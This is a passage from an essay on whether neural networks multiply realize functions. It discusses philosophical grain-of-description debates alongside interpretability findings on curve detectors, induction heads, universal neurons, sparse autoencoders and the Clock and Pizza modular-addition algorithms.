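More recent work shows that layers also counteract one another in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total in seven families of language model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of the families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. The pattern was absent early in training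 and developed gradually. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

This kind of correction could look like self-repair. If a layer normally cancels part of the previous layer's output, disabling the previous layer leaves less to cancel, which offsets some of the loss without any new realizer. But Patrawala and colleagues treat the two phenomena as distinct, and correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain every case. Layers 18 and 20 are not neighbours, and GPT-2, where researchers first reported backup heads, belongs to one of the two model families that lack the correction. To find out whether backup heads are a second realizer, researchers would have to trace what information the heads use and check whether they reach the answer by a different route.

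## The case that the answer depends on the level of description

According to the third position, the claim that two networks perform one function in two ways is incomplete until someone states how finely to describe both the function and the mechanism. On this view, the level of description determines whether copies of BERT that label ordinary sentences equally well share a function, and whether a backup attention head is a second realizer or a spare part of the first.

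Bechtel and Mundale used this point to explain why multiple realizability had seemed so plausible. Putnam treated hunger as one mental state in humans and octopuses. That takes a very abstract description, since the two species look for different foods in different ways. But philosophers described brains so finely that no human brain state could match an octopus's. Describing minds coarsely and brains finely makes mental states appear to have many realizers. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if we describe both coarsely, the same mental state goes with activity in the same brain areas, and if we describe both finely, each difference in the brain goes with some difference in the mind.

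They add that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. Neuroscientists group brain areas broadly, across individuals and species, which lets them predict how damage to an area will affect an animal they have not yet studied.

The advice to describe minds and brains at the same level of detail is hard to follow because the two kinds of description have no common scale. The outputs of two BERT models usually agree on ordinary sentences, for example, but nobody has a rule for how similar their weights must be to count as equally close.

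A coarse description can also give reductionists less than they want. McGrath and Russin imagine extending the idea of a brain area to artificial networks, so that anything involved in executive function (roughly, planning and self-control) counts as prefrontal cortex. Executive function would then have one realizer. But that realizer would itself be a functional kind that both living tissue and silicon could realize, so the identity theory's victory would be "pyrrhic". The objection has less force when two networks differ only in their random seed, because they are similar enough that one description can cover both and still mention units and weights.

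### Corkscrews and eyes

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro asked which differences between realizers are relevant. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because colour does not help remove corks. Shapiro said the same of a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one, since both metals are rigid enough to remove a cork.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting dilemma. If two things that perform the same function share the properties that enable them to do so, they are one realization, like the two corkscrews. If they do not, they are different kinds of thing, and we can say little about both beyond the function we used to group them. Shapiro called the laws that cover such a group "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice. Either way, we do not get a kind that is both multiply realized and useful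 to science.

Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replied that natural selection makes relevant differences between realizers overwhelmingly probable. Selection favours structures for their effects, so it cannot distinguish between two structures with the same effects. For example, most genes are made of DNA, but retroviruses use RNA, and prions, which are proteins, pass on their shape without either. Training resembles selection because it adjusts weights according to their effect on the network's error. However, Rosenberg's argument requires that the search can reach at least two good solutions, and the comparison of seeds is partly meant to test whether training can do this.

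In 2004, Mark Couch divided the dispute into two steps. A defender of multiple realization has to show that the realizers are of different types and that their functions are of the same type. A critic can challenge either step, and which one is weak varies from case to case. Couch compared the eyes of octopuses and primates at a finer grain than Putnam had, and found different pigments, different retinas and different ways of focusing. But the eyes respond to different light and react at different speeds, so their functions are only similar, and the second step fails. It also fails for the copies of BERT if every answer they give counts as part of their function.

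### Two networks for one function

Very small networks can pass Couch's second step exactly. Suppose that a network receives a number x between −1 and 1 and has to output its size without its sign, so that 0.5 and −0.5 both give 0.5. Network A does this with two hidden units, meaning units between the input and the output:

h₁ = max(0, x)  h₂ = max(0, −x)  output = h₁ + h₂

One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. As in Li and colleagues' image classifiers, swapping the units changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of n hidden units can be ordered in n! ways (3,628,800 for ten units), but the reordered networks are not different realizations because they fail Couch's first step, as the coloured corkscrews do.

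A less obviously trivial change is to multiply the weight into h₁ by 5 and divide the weight out of it by 5. Its activation becomes five times as large, and the output stays the same. Kenneth Aizawa has argued that compensating differences of this general kind answer Shapiro's dilemma, because they allow realizers to differ in relevant properties while the function remains exactly the same. But this change amounts to measuring the activation on a different scale, like giving a distance in feet instead of metres, so exact compensation is not enough to make a second realization.

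Network B is a better candidate:

h₁ = max(0, x)  h₂ = max(0, x + 1)  output = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

B's second unit and the constant together produce −x, which is right for negative inputs, and the first unit corrects it for positive ones. A and B give the same output for every input from −1 to 1, but two tests in the table distinguish them.

| Test | A | A with units swapped | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
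| Input −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 0.5, with the unit max(0, x) disabled | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Input −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both networks contain the unit max(0, x), so a search for matching features would find it in both. But disabling it has different effects in the two networks because it belongs to a different circuit in each.

If we treat single units as the parts and consider only inputs from −1 to 1, A and B pass both of Couch's steps. A critic can still reject the second step by including −2 among the inputs, or the first by describing the mechanisms more coarsely. Within the range, B's second activation equals A's first minus A's second, plus 1, though this conversion fails at −2, where B's second unit switches off. A comparison that ignores such conversions would treat the two layers as the same, and researchers face a similar choice when the activations of separately trained networks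 differ by a rotation.

The example also weakens the second half of Shapiro's dilemma. A and B have different circuits, but what they share is not dull, because it determines the output for every input in the range. Someone who only uses the networks within that range needs to know nothing else, though they would need to know the circuit if they planned to disable a unit.

### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing a system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. The computational level describes the register's task, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding the last decimal digits first and carrying to the next column. The implementation level describes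 the mechanical parts or silicon circuits that carry out those steps.

These levels separate two claims that "multiple realizability" can cover. The first is that different algorithms perform the same task. A and B are an example if we describe A as splitting the inputs by sign and B as negating them and then correcting the result. The second is that different implementations carry out the same algorithm, as when horseshoe crabs and mammals perform lateral inhibition with different cells. Researchers who ask whether two seeds produced different circuits may have either claim in mind. A difference in algorithm threatens generalization more, because a researcher who has the wrong algorithm will probably mispredict what happens when a part fails.

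Marr's levels do not provide a criterion for when two procedures count as the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested a way to compare algorithms without first describing them. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built 100 networks for each procedure, with various designs and weights, all at least 96 percent accurate.

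They then scored pairs of networks on congruity. The score is near 1 if each network's activations resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of a variant that uses its own procedure, and near 0 if the variant's are almost always closer. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the group of sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

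The scores are compatible with treating upward and downward sorting of a list as one algorithm or as two. The two procedures clearly belong together when compared with counting, but the measure can still distinguish them. There is a similar disagreement over whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two.

### Wholes and their parts

Carl Gillett objected in 2003 that Shapiro's argument depends on a "flat" view of realization, on which a property and its realizers belong to the same object. Gillett defends a "dimensioned" view, on which the realizers can belong to the object's parts. For example, hardness is a property of a diamond, but the properties and bonds that realize it belong to the diamond's carbon atoms. On this view, the steel and aluminium corkscrews can be different realizations even though both are rigid, because different atoms make them rigid.

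The dimensioned view suits neural networks, since researchers explain what a circuit does by what its units and weights contribute. But it makes multiple realization easy to find, because two circuits that work alike as wholes could count as different realizers if their units contribute in slightly different ways. Aizawa and Gillett accept a consequence of this kind, arguing that there is "massive multiple realization" at every level, from the proteins in neurons to social interactions.

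Multiple realization of this sort is no reason to think that one realizer is a poor guide to another. Someone who has used a steel corkscrew knows how to use an aluminium one. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro base their account on the "job description" of multiple realization, which is to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. Differences between the atoms in corkscrews would not do a comparable job. Aizawa and Gillett might not object, because they deny that multiple realization makes psychology methodologically independent of neuroscience.

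### What makes a grain principled

If any level of description is allowed, a defender of the radical thesis can describe circuits so finely that no two match, and a critic can describe them so coarsely that none differ. Sun and Toneva examine both extremes, noting that only one setting of the weights implements an interpretation that has to include every detail of a circuit, while every circuit with the right outputs implements one that includes only inputs and outputs. At either extreme, we can answer the question from definitions alone, without looking inside a network.

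In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro think the consensus in favour of multiple realization has survived fifty years of objections partly because of a related mistake. In their view, many philosophers regard minds as computational and take it as obvious that anything computational is multiply realizable. The word "abstract" makes this inference look safer than it is, because it applies both to abstract objects such as numbers and to descriptions that leave out detail. We can describe water as the stuff that fills the oceans, but leaving out its chemistry does not make water multiply realizable. Similarly, calling a unit a car detector without saying how it works does not show that car detectors work in more than one way.

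Polger and Shapiro also insist that multiple realizability should be a fact about the world and not just about how we describe it. The third position meets this requirement, because choosing a grain settles only what we are asking. Once we have decided to ask whether disabling max(0, x) has the same effect in A and B, the answer depends on the networks and not on our wording.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a network has one true division into parts. They propose to judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. We can apply this standard by describing one network at a chosen level of detail, then using the description to predict how a network trained from a different seed will behave when we disable the corresponding part or give the network inputs unlike its training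 examples. If the predictions fail, either the description was too coarse or the networks work differently. If a detail never improves the predictions, as with the order of the hidden units, the description doesn't need it.

By this test, a description that groups A and B together is good enough to predict the outputs for inputs between −1 and 1, but not for an input of −2. Colin Klein similarly argued that most discoveries about brittle steel do not carry over to brittle glass, which is a reason to doubt that "brittle" names a scientific kind. If discoveries about one network's curve detectors did not carry over to another's, we would have the same reason to doubt that "curve detector" names one.

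The grain that the test picks out depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how often a model will make mistakes may need only a coarse description, while an engineer trying to remove one behaviour needs a finer one. Elliott Sober argued that no objective rule ranks breadth above depth in explanation. Polger and Shapiro largely leave it to scientists in the relevant field to decide which differences matter, and require that those differences help to produce the shared function. Couch objected that scientists in the same field often disagree about how to classify what they study. The problem is worse in interpretability, because the field is young and has no settled classification. Researchers can at least state their grain before they compare two networks, so that neither side can adjust it to suit the result.

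## Which features and circuits recur in vision and language networks

The curve detector is one of the most closely studied features in neural networks. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten units in a single layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Together, the ten units cover almost all orientations. The curve detectors formed while the network was trained only to label photographs.

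A unit that responds to curves in photographs might instead detect something that tends to accompany them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the ten units showed clocks. The researchers therefore drew artificial curves, which raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changes of colour and lighting made little difference. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. The team estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the unit's total activation. Some of the rest came from photographs whose curves Cammarata had missed. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations.

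Olah and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. It covers a five-by-five grid of positions, so 25 weights connect it to each simpler detector. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the weights are strongly positive along an arc across the grid and near or below zero around it. The weights along the arc are negative when the two prefer opposite orientations.

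Suppose the arc covers five positions, and at each one the matching detector has a weight of 1 and the opposite detector has a weight of −1. If all five matching detectors have an activation of 2, they add 10 to the unit's total. If the opposite detectors have that activation instead, they subtract 10 and the unit stays at zero. In effect, the unit checks for a short piece of the right curve at each point along the arc. A unit that prefers another orientation has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

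In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building curve detectors with hand-set weights. These detectors responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of sizes and orientations, so the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found them in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and in plain networks they trained from scratch. The same four classifiers contain high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. The researchers had not expected these detectors, which makes it harder to argue that they found them by looking for what they had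 in mind.

The researchers identified these units by what they respond to and had not yet compared the weights behind them in different networks. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that the feature recurs more than the claim that the circuit does.

Curve detectors in many models also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. Detecting curves does not obviously require combing, so its recurrence suggests that these units share more than their function, possibly a circuit. Combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire a curve detector, which would be evidence that different networks use similar wiring. But networks may also learn it from the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, in which case similar training photographs would explain why it recurs. Cammarata and colleagues do not favour either explanation.

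### Induction heads

In language models, the best-known recurring circuit is one that continues repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as two attention heads in different layers. Suppose that a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit then works as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
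2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to positions that carry this information, and so to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

The procedure does not depend on what the words are and works even on random tokens that the model has never seen together. It fails when a pattern in the text changes. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Models became worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter" at the point in training when induction heads form.

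Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised the attended token's score. In models with more than one layer, such heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. One-layer models never developed them, as expected, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The timing also fits Trott's finding, in other models, that previous-token heads emerge after about two billion tokens.

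The paper's more ambitious claim is that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. Its measure of in-context learning is the difference between the model's prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Before induction heads formed, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats, so the typical probability the model gave to the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

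The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is causal in small models. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In small models that also have MLP layers, disabling the heads showed that they contribute to in-context learning, but the evidence that they account for most of it was weaker. The researchers also changed the architecture so that each head could combine information about a token and the one before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in training in deeper models than it had without the change.

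For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. The researchers did not disable heads in their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots from each model's training. Induction heads and in-context learning appeared at about the same time, but both might depend on something else the model learned then, such as a general ability to combine computations from different layers.

These results are good evidence that induction heads recur in models of many sizes, but weaker evidence that in-context learning has the same realizer in all of them. The definition of an induction head is also partly functional, since it specifies where a head attends and what effect it has, but not its weights. Two heads could meet it in different ways, much as the eyes of crabs and mammals perform lateral inhibition in different ways.

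### Induction heads in newer models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in a wider range of open models, including OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time. These models are still far smaller than today's leading systems. Xu gave them sequences of random tokens in which token A was followed by token B and appeared again at the end. A head qualified if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as much as it would with evenly spread attention. Xu then compared the effect of disabling the qualifying heads with that of disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers.

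In every model, a circuit of three to six heads was necessary for predicting B. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, disabling the six heads that Xu had picked out cut accuracy from 16.1 percent to 0.85 percent, while disabling the control heads cut it only to 10.6 percent. Disabling any one of the three induction heads among the six lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while disabling any one of the three previous-token heads lowered it by at most one point. But the test is hard, and even before Xu disabled any heads, the three largest models predicted B on random tokens only 1 to 5 percent of the time.

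Three of the models each had a single head that attended to the previous token more than 20,000 times as much as it would if its attention were spread evenly, but this head was in a different layer in each model.

Xu also tested whether a circuit stays in the same heads as one network continues to train, which bears on the radical thesis's claim about single systems. Xu trained the 124-million-parameter model on one collection of web text, then on another. The same five heads met the standard for induction before and after the second round of training. This was a mild test, because both collections consisted of English web pages and the second round was short.

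One comparison of networks trained from different seeds favours the radical thesis. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories, using a different seed each time, and mixed in texts in which a secret code appears and must later be recalled. All six networks learned to retrieve the code, but the attention heads Xu identified were in the first of eight layers in one network and in the last three layers in the other five.

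Attention heads in different layers may use different mechanisms, because a head in the first layer receives only the tokens and their positions, whereas a head near the end can use whatever the earlier layers have computed. A different location does not always mean a different mechanism, as we saw with language in the two hemispheres of the brain.

Xu's results are inconsistent about how separate these solutions are. Xu writes in the experiment's summary that disabling the heads found in one network had no effect on any other. But in the detailed results, the accuracy of one late-layer network fell from 53 to 27 percent without its own four heads, and to 25 percent without the four first-layer heads found in the other network. Xu concludes that both networks use those first-layer heads.

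That would be a remarkable coincidence, because nothing links the numbering of heads in one network to the numbering in another, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from the 16 in a layer. The control Xu reports for the late-layer network disabled only late heads, so disabling any four first-layer heads might have done similar damage. The two networks also differed in accuracy when Xu tested them, which makes it harder to argue that they performed the same function.

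### Single neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual MLP neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. They recorded the neurons' activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they then found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

They also compared each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, to check whether single neurons match better than arbitrary directions do. Their score was

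excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture)

They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8 would not qualify if the random mixtures averaged 0.35, because the difference is only 0.45. This standard is stricter than the one Li and colleagues used for image classifiers, which did not subtract a baseline.

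In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or just over 1 percent, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. The researchers had chosen models with the same design and training data to make matches as likely as possible. They took the low figures as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

The few universal neurons usually have a clear function. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT2-medium has a universal neuron that responds to the letter on its own and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. One neuron responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of most other neurons follow a bell curve, which is more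 typical of neurons that mix several features.

The five GPT2-medium models are more alike in their overall organization than in their individual neurons. Some neurons raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years, and others lower them. In all five models, neurons that raise scores become more common after about the halfway point of the layers, and neurons that lower scores become much more common at the very end. At this coarser level of description the networks look similar, even though about 99 percent of the neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' reference model have no universal partner.

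In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They compared one reference model with each of the others and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at three points in training, under three thresholds for excess correlation.

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 (%) | Threshold 0.5 (%) | Threshold 0.6 (%) |
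|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share of neurons that count as universal depends far more on the threshold than on the stage of training. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large. Most of these neurons had formed by the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, and the study has no earlier measurements to show when they emerged. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one measurement were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90 percent. A neuron with a counterpart in other networks therefore tends to keep its role within its own network, at least during the middle half of training.

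Nandan and colleagues also disabled neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Disabling the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. They report that disabling all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that the models hardly need about 94 percent of the neurons in their MLP layers, which would be very surprising. The result would be much easier to believe if the researchers had disabled only an equal number of non-universal neurons, but the paper describes disabling all of them. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer to conclude only that universal neurons affect the models' output.

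### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Matching neurons one by one misses any feature that a network spreads over several neurons. Researchers look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

activations ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is a direction, and each z gives the strength of that direction for the current input. Almost all the z's are zero for any one input. The number of directions, m, is the autoencoder's width. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one feature, such as references to jazz.

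According to Nandan and colleagues, Michael Lan and colleagues used this method in 2025 to compare different language models, and found significant agreement between the models' features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report figures for two models from different developers, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers checked whether features in the two models were active on the same texts, because the models' lists have different lengths and directions in one could not be compared with directions in the other.

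Each autoencoder had 131,072 features. About 11,000 of them (8 percent) had a match in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 percent) had one with a correlation of at least 0.5. The shared features include ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and the half-angle identities of trigonometry. That last example is strikingly specific for two separately developed models to share, but most features had no match even at the lower threshold.

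Those missing matches may come from the autoencoders rather than from differences between the models, because an autoencoder also starts from random weights and can learn different features each time it is trained. Peng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which autoencoders learned different features when only the autoencoder's random seed changed.

Such a comparison uses a single model with the same weights and activations, so the mismatches come from the tool, not the network. They are therefore not evidence of multiple realization.

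To explain why autoencoders vary, Peng and colleagues suppose that a model's activations are built from a fixed set of features. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an autoencoder recovers the most common features first and combines features if it has too few directions. For example, an autoencoder with only two directions to represent the three features "pet", "dog" and "cat" does best by learning "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", which leaves no direction for pets in general. The theory predicts that common features survive when researchers train wider autoencoders. About 70 percent of the directions found at a width of 4,096 reappeared at every larger width up to 131,072. The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different selections of text share the features that are common in both. Pairs of these autoencoders with a width of 16,384 shared between 26 and 59 percent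 of their directions.

Other studies also suggest that some autoencoder features are much more reliable than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained 21 autoencoders with different seeds on each layer of GPT-2. Features that kept reappearing across seeds were more common in deeper layers. They were also much more likely than unstable features to have a counterpart in the next layer, which suggests that they reflect something in the network.

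The result also depends on how researchers count matches. An autoencoder uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another to write it back into the activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses two counts, and the stricter one requires both sets of weights to match.

Autoencoders can give unstable results even where the networks they analyze agree. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve equations from physics, autoencoders trained from different seeds gave "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same network's activations. Their average similarity was only about 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet networks trained from different seeds gave stable results on a measure of how localized their causally important features are.

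A comparison between networks therefore needs a baseline from autoencoders trained on the same network. If, to use invented numbers, 50 percent of features match between two networks and 60 percent match between two autoencoders trained on one network, the 50 percent should be judged against 60 percent rather than 100. To judge the 8 percent match between the two embedding models, we would need the agreement between seeds at a width of 131,072, calculated by the same method. Measures that compare whole representations don't require picking out individual features, though they have other problems.

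### How much of a network recurs

The parts that clearly recur make up a small share of any network. In the 124-million-parameter model that Xu studied, the induction circuit consists of five of the 144 heads, or about 3.5 percent. At the usual threshold, between 1 and 6 percent of the neurons in the models tested count as universal.

Xu reports a higher figure for attention heads in general, with 17 to 19 percent doing identifiable specialized work in models of different sizes. But Xu classified only the highest-ranked fifth of the heads (30 of 144 in the smaller models and 80 of 384 in the larger one), so the share could not have exceeded 21 percent. Another method, which counted heads that attend to the induction target more than expected by chance, gave about 18 percent in two of the models, but 4.7, 25.8 and 27.3 percent in three models with about a billion active parameters. Specialized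 heads also do not necessarily recur in other networks.

A few components can account for much of a network's behavior, as induction heads do in small attention-only models. So if only 5 percent of two networks' neurons match, it doesn't follow that the networks are 95 percent different.

We know much less about neurons that have no match in other networks. Some probably carry features that other networks also have but spread differently across their neurons, as Li and colleagues found in the early layers of image classifiers. Others may carry features that only one network has. Researchers have also mostly studied parts that already looked meaningful, so the curve detector and the induction head may not be typical.

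The unmatched parts are not yet evidence for the radical thesis either, because an unmatched neuron may have a function that no neuron in the other network shares. A defender would have to show that the unmatched parts perform the same function in different ways. To settle the matter, researchers need two networks that are known to compute the same thing and whose mechanisms are simple enough to trace in full.

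## Clock and Pizza: two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task with p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs. They trained the networks on 80 percent of the pairs and kept only the networks that got all the remaining pairs right. The networks they compared therefore give the same answers, unlike the copies of BERT, which agreed on most ordinary sentences but not all. Yet the networks use at least two different algorithms, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock and Pizza.

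### Numbers on a circle

A network starts this task with no information about the size or order of the numbers. It has a list of values for each number, called an embedding, which training adjusts. For each pair of inputs, it scores every possible answer c and outputs the one with the highest score.

Clock and Pizza both use embeddings that lie on a circle:

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

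The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. With p = 12 and a frequency of 1, each number is 30 degrees past the last, as on a clock face, so 6 is at 180 degrees and 8 is at 240. With a frequency of 5, each step is 150 degrees and the numbers go round five times. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

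### Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) discovered the Clock algorithm in one-layer transformers, most of them trained on addition mod 113. Clock adds the angles of the two numbers. In the 12-hour example, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

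The network has coordinates to work with rather than angles, so it finds the new position from two identities:

- cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 8 and 6 these give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees. The network then compares this point with the position of each possible answer:

score of c = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

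The right answer, 2, scores 1. The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

Clock has to multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. An attention head can do this, unlike a weighted sum, because it multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight that also depends on the inputs. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, two of the four heads computed such products, each for a single frequency. The other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

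That network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their Clock scores accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing any one of these frequencies from the scores sharply raised the network's error, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it.

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With p = 113 and a frequency of 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At a frequency of 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If we add the scores from both frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and this wrong one gets about 0.01.

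### Pizza

Pizza avoids multiplying the inputs by averaging the two embeddings instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For 8 and 6, the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), a point 0.87 from the centre at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

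The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, but its average is at 30 degrees, opposite 210. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees. All the pairs whose answer is 2 have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line an average is on.

Absolute values help here because they ignore the difference between the two ends of a line. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. If the average is the point (x, y), a simple version of Pizza therefore computes two new coordinates:

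- |x| − |y|
- (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 8 and 6, these come to 0.32 and 0.61, which gives a point at 63 degrees, closer to 2 than to any other number. A network whose units replace negative totals with zero can easily compute absolute values, which is all that Network A, the two-unit example discussed earlier, did.

The final score differs from Clock's by one factor, the length of the average:

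score of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The table compares the two algorithms on a 12-hour clock with a frequency of 1.

| Sum | Angle in Clock | Average in Pizza | Angle after doubling | Score of right answer, Clock | Score of right answer, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 60° | length 1 at 30° | 60° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 60° | length 0.87 at 210° | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 300° | length 0 | none | 1 | 0 |

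Pizza fails on 8 + 2 because 8 and 2 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre and all 12 answers score zero. The same happens with 7 + 1 and 9 + 3, although the three sums have different answers.

With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, which is another reason for using several frequencies in Pizza. Zhong and colleagues' main Pizza network used frequencies of 3, 17 and 44. At a frequency of 3, the numbers 10 and 0 are almost opposite and their average has a length of only 0.03, but at a frequency of 17 the length is 0.93. The network got 32.8 percent of pairs right when the researchers kept just one circle, and 99.7 percent when they kept all three main circles.

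The network also had a companion for each main circle, with twice the frequency, which adds a term that is largest where the main circle is weakest:

−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

In the 12-hour example, this term gives the right answer to 8 + 2 a score of 1. If the companion is 0.4 times as strong as the main circle, the right answer scores 0.4 for 8 + 2, 0.6 for 1 + 1 and 0.67 for 8 + 6, so the network no longer fails on opposite numbers. In the trained network, the companions raised accuracy only from 99.7 to 100 percent, but Zhong and colleagues suspect that they matter more early in training.

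### How a layer doubles an angle

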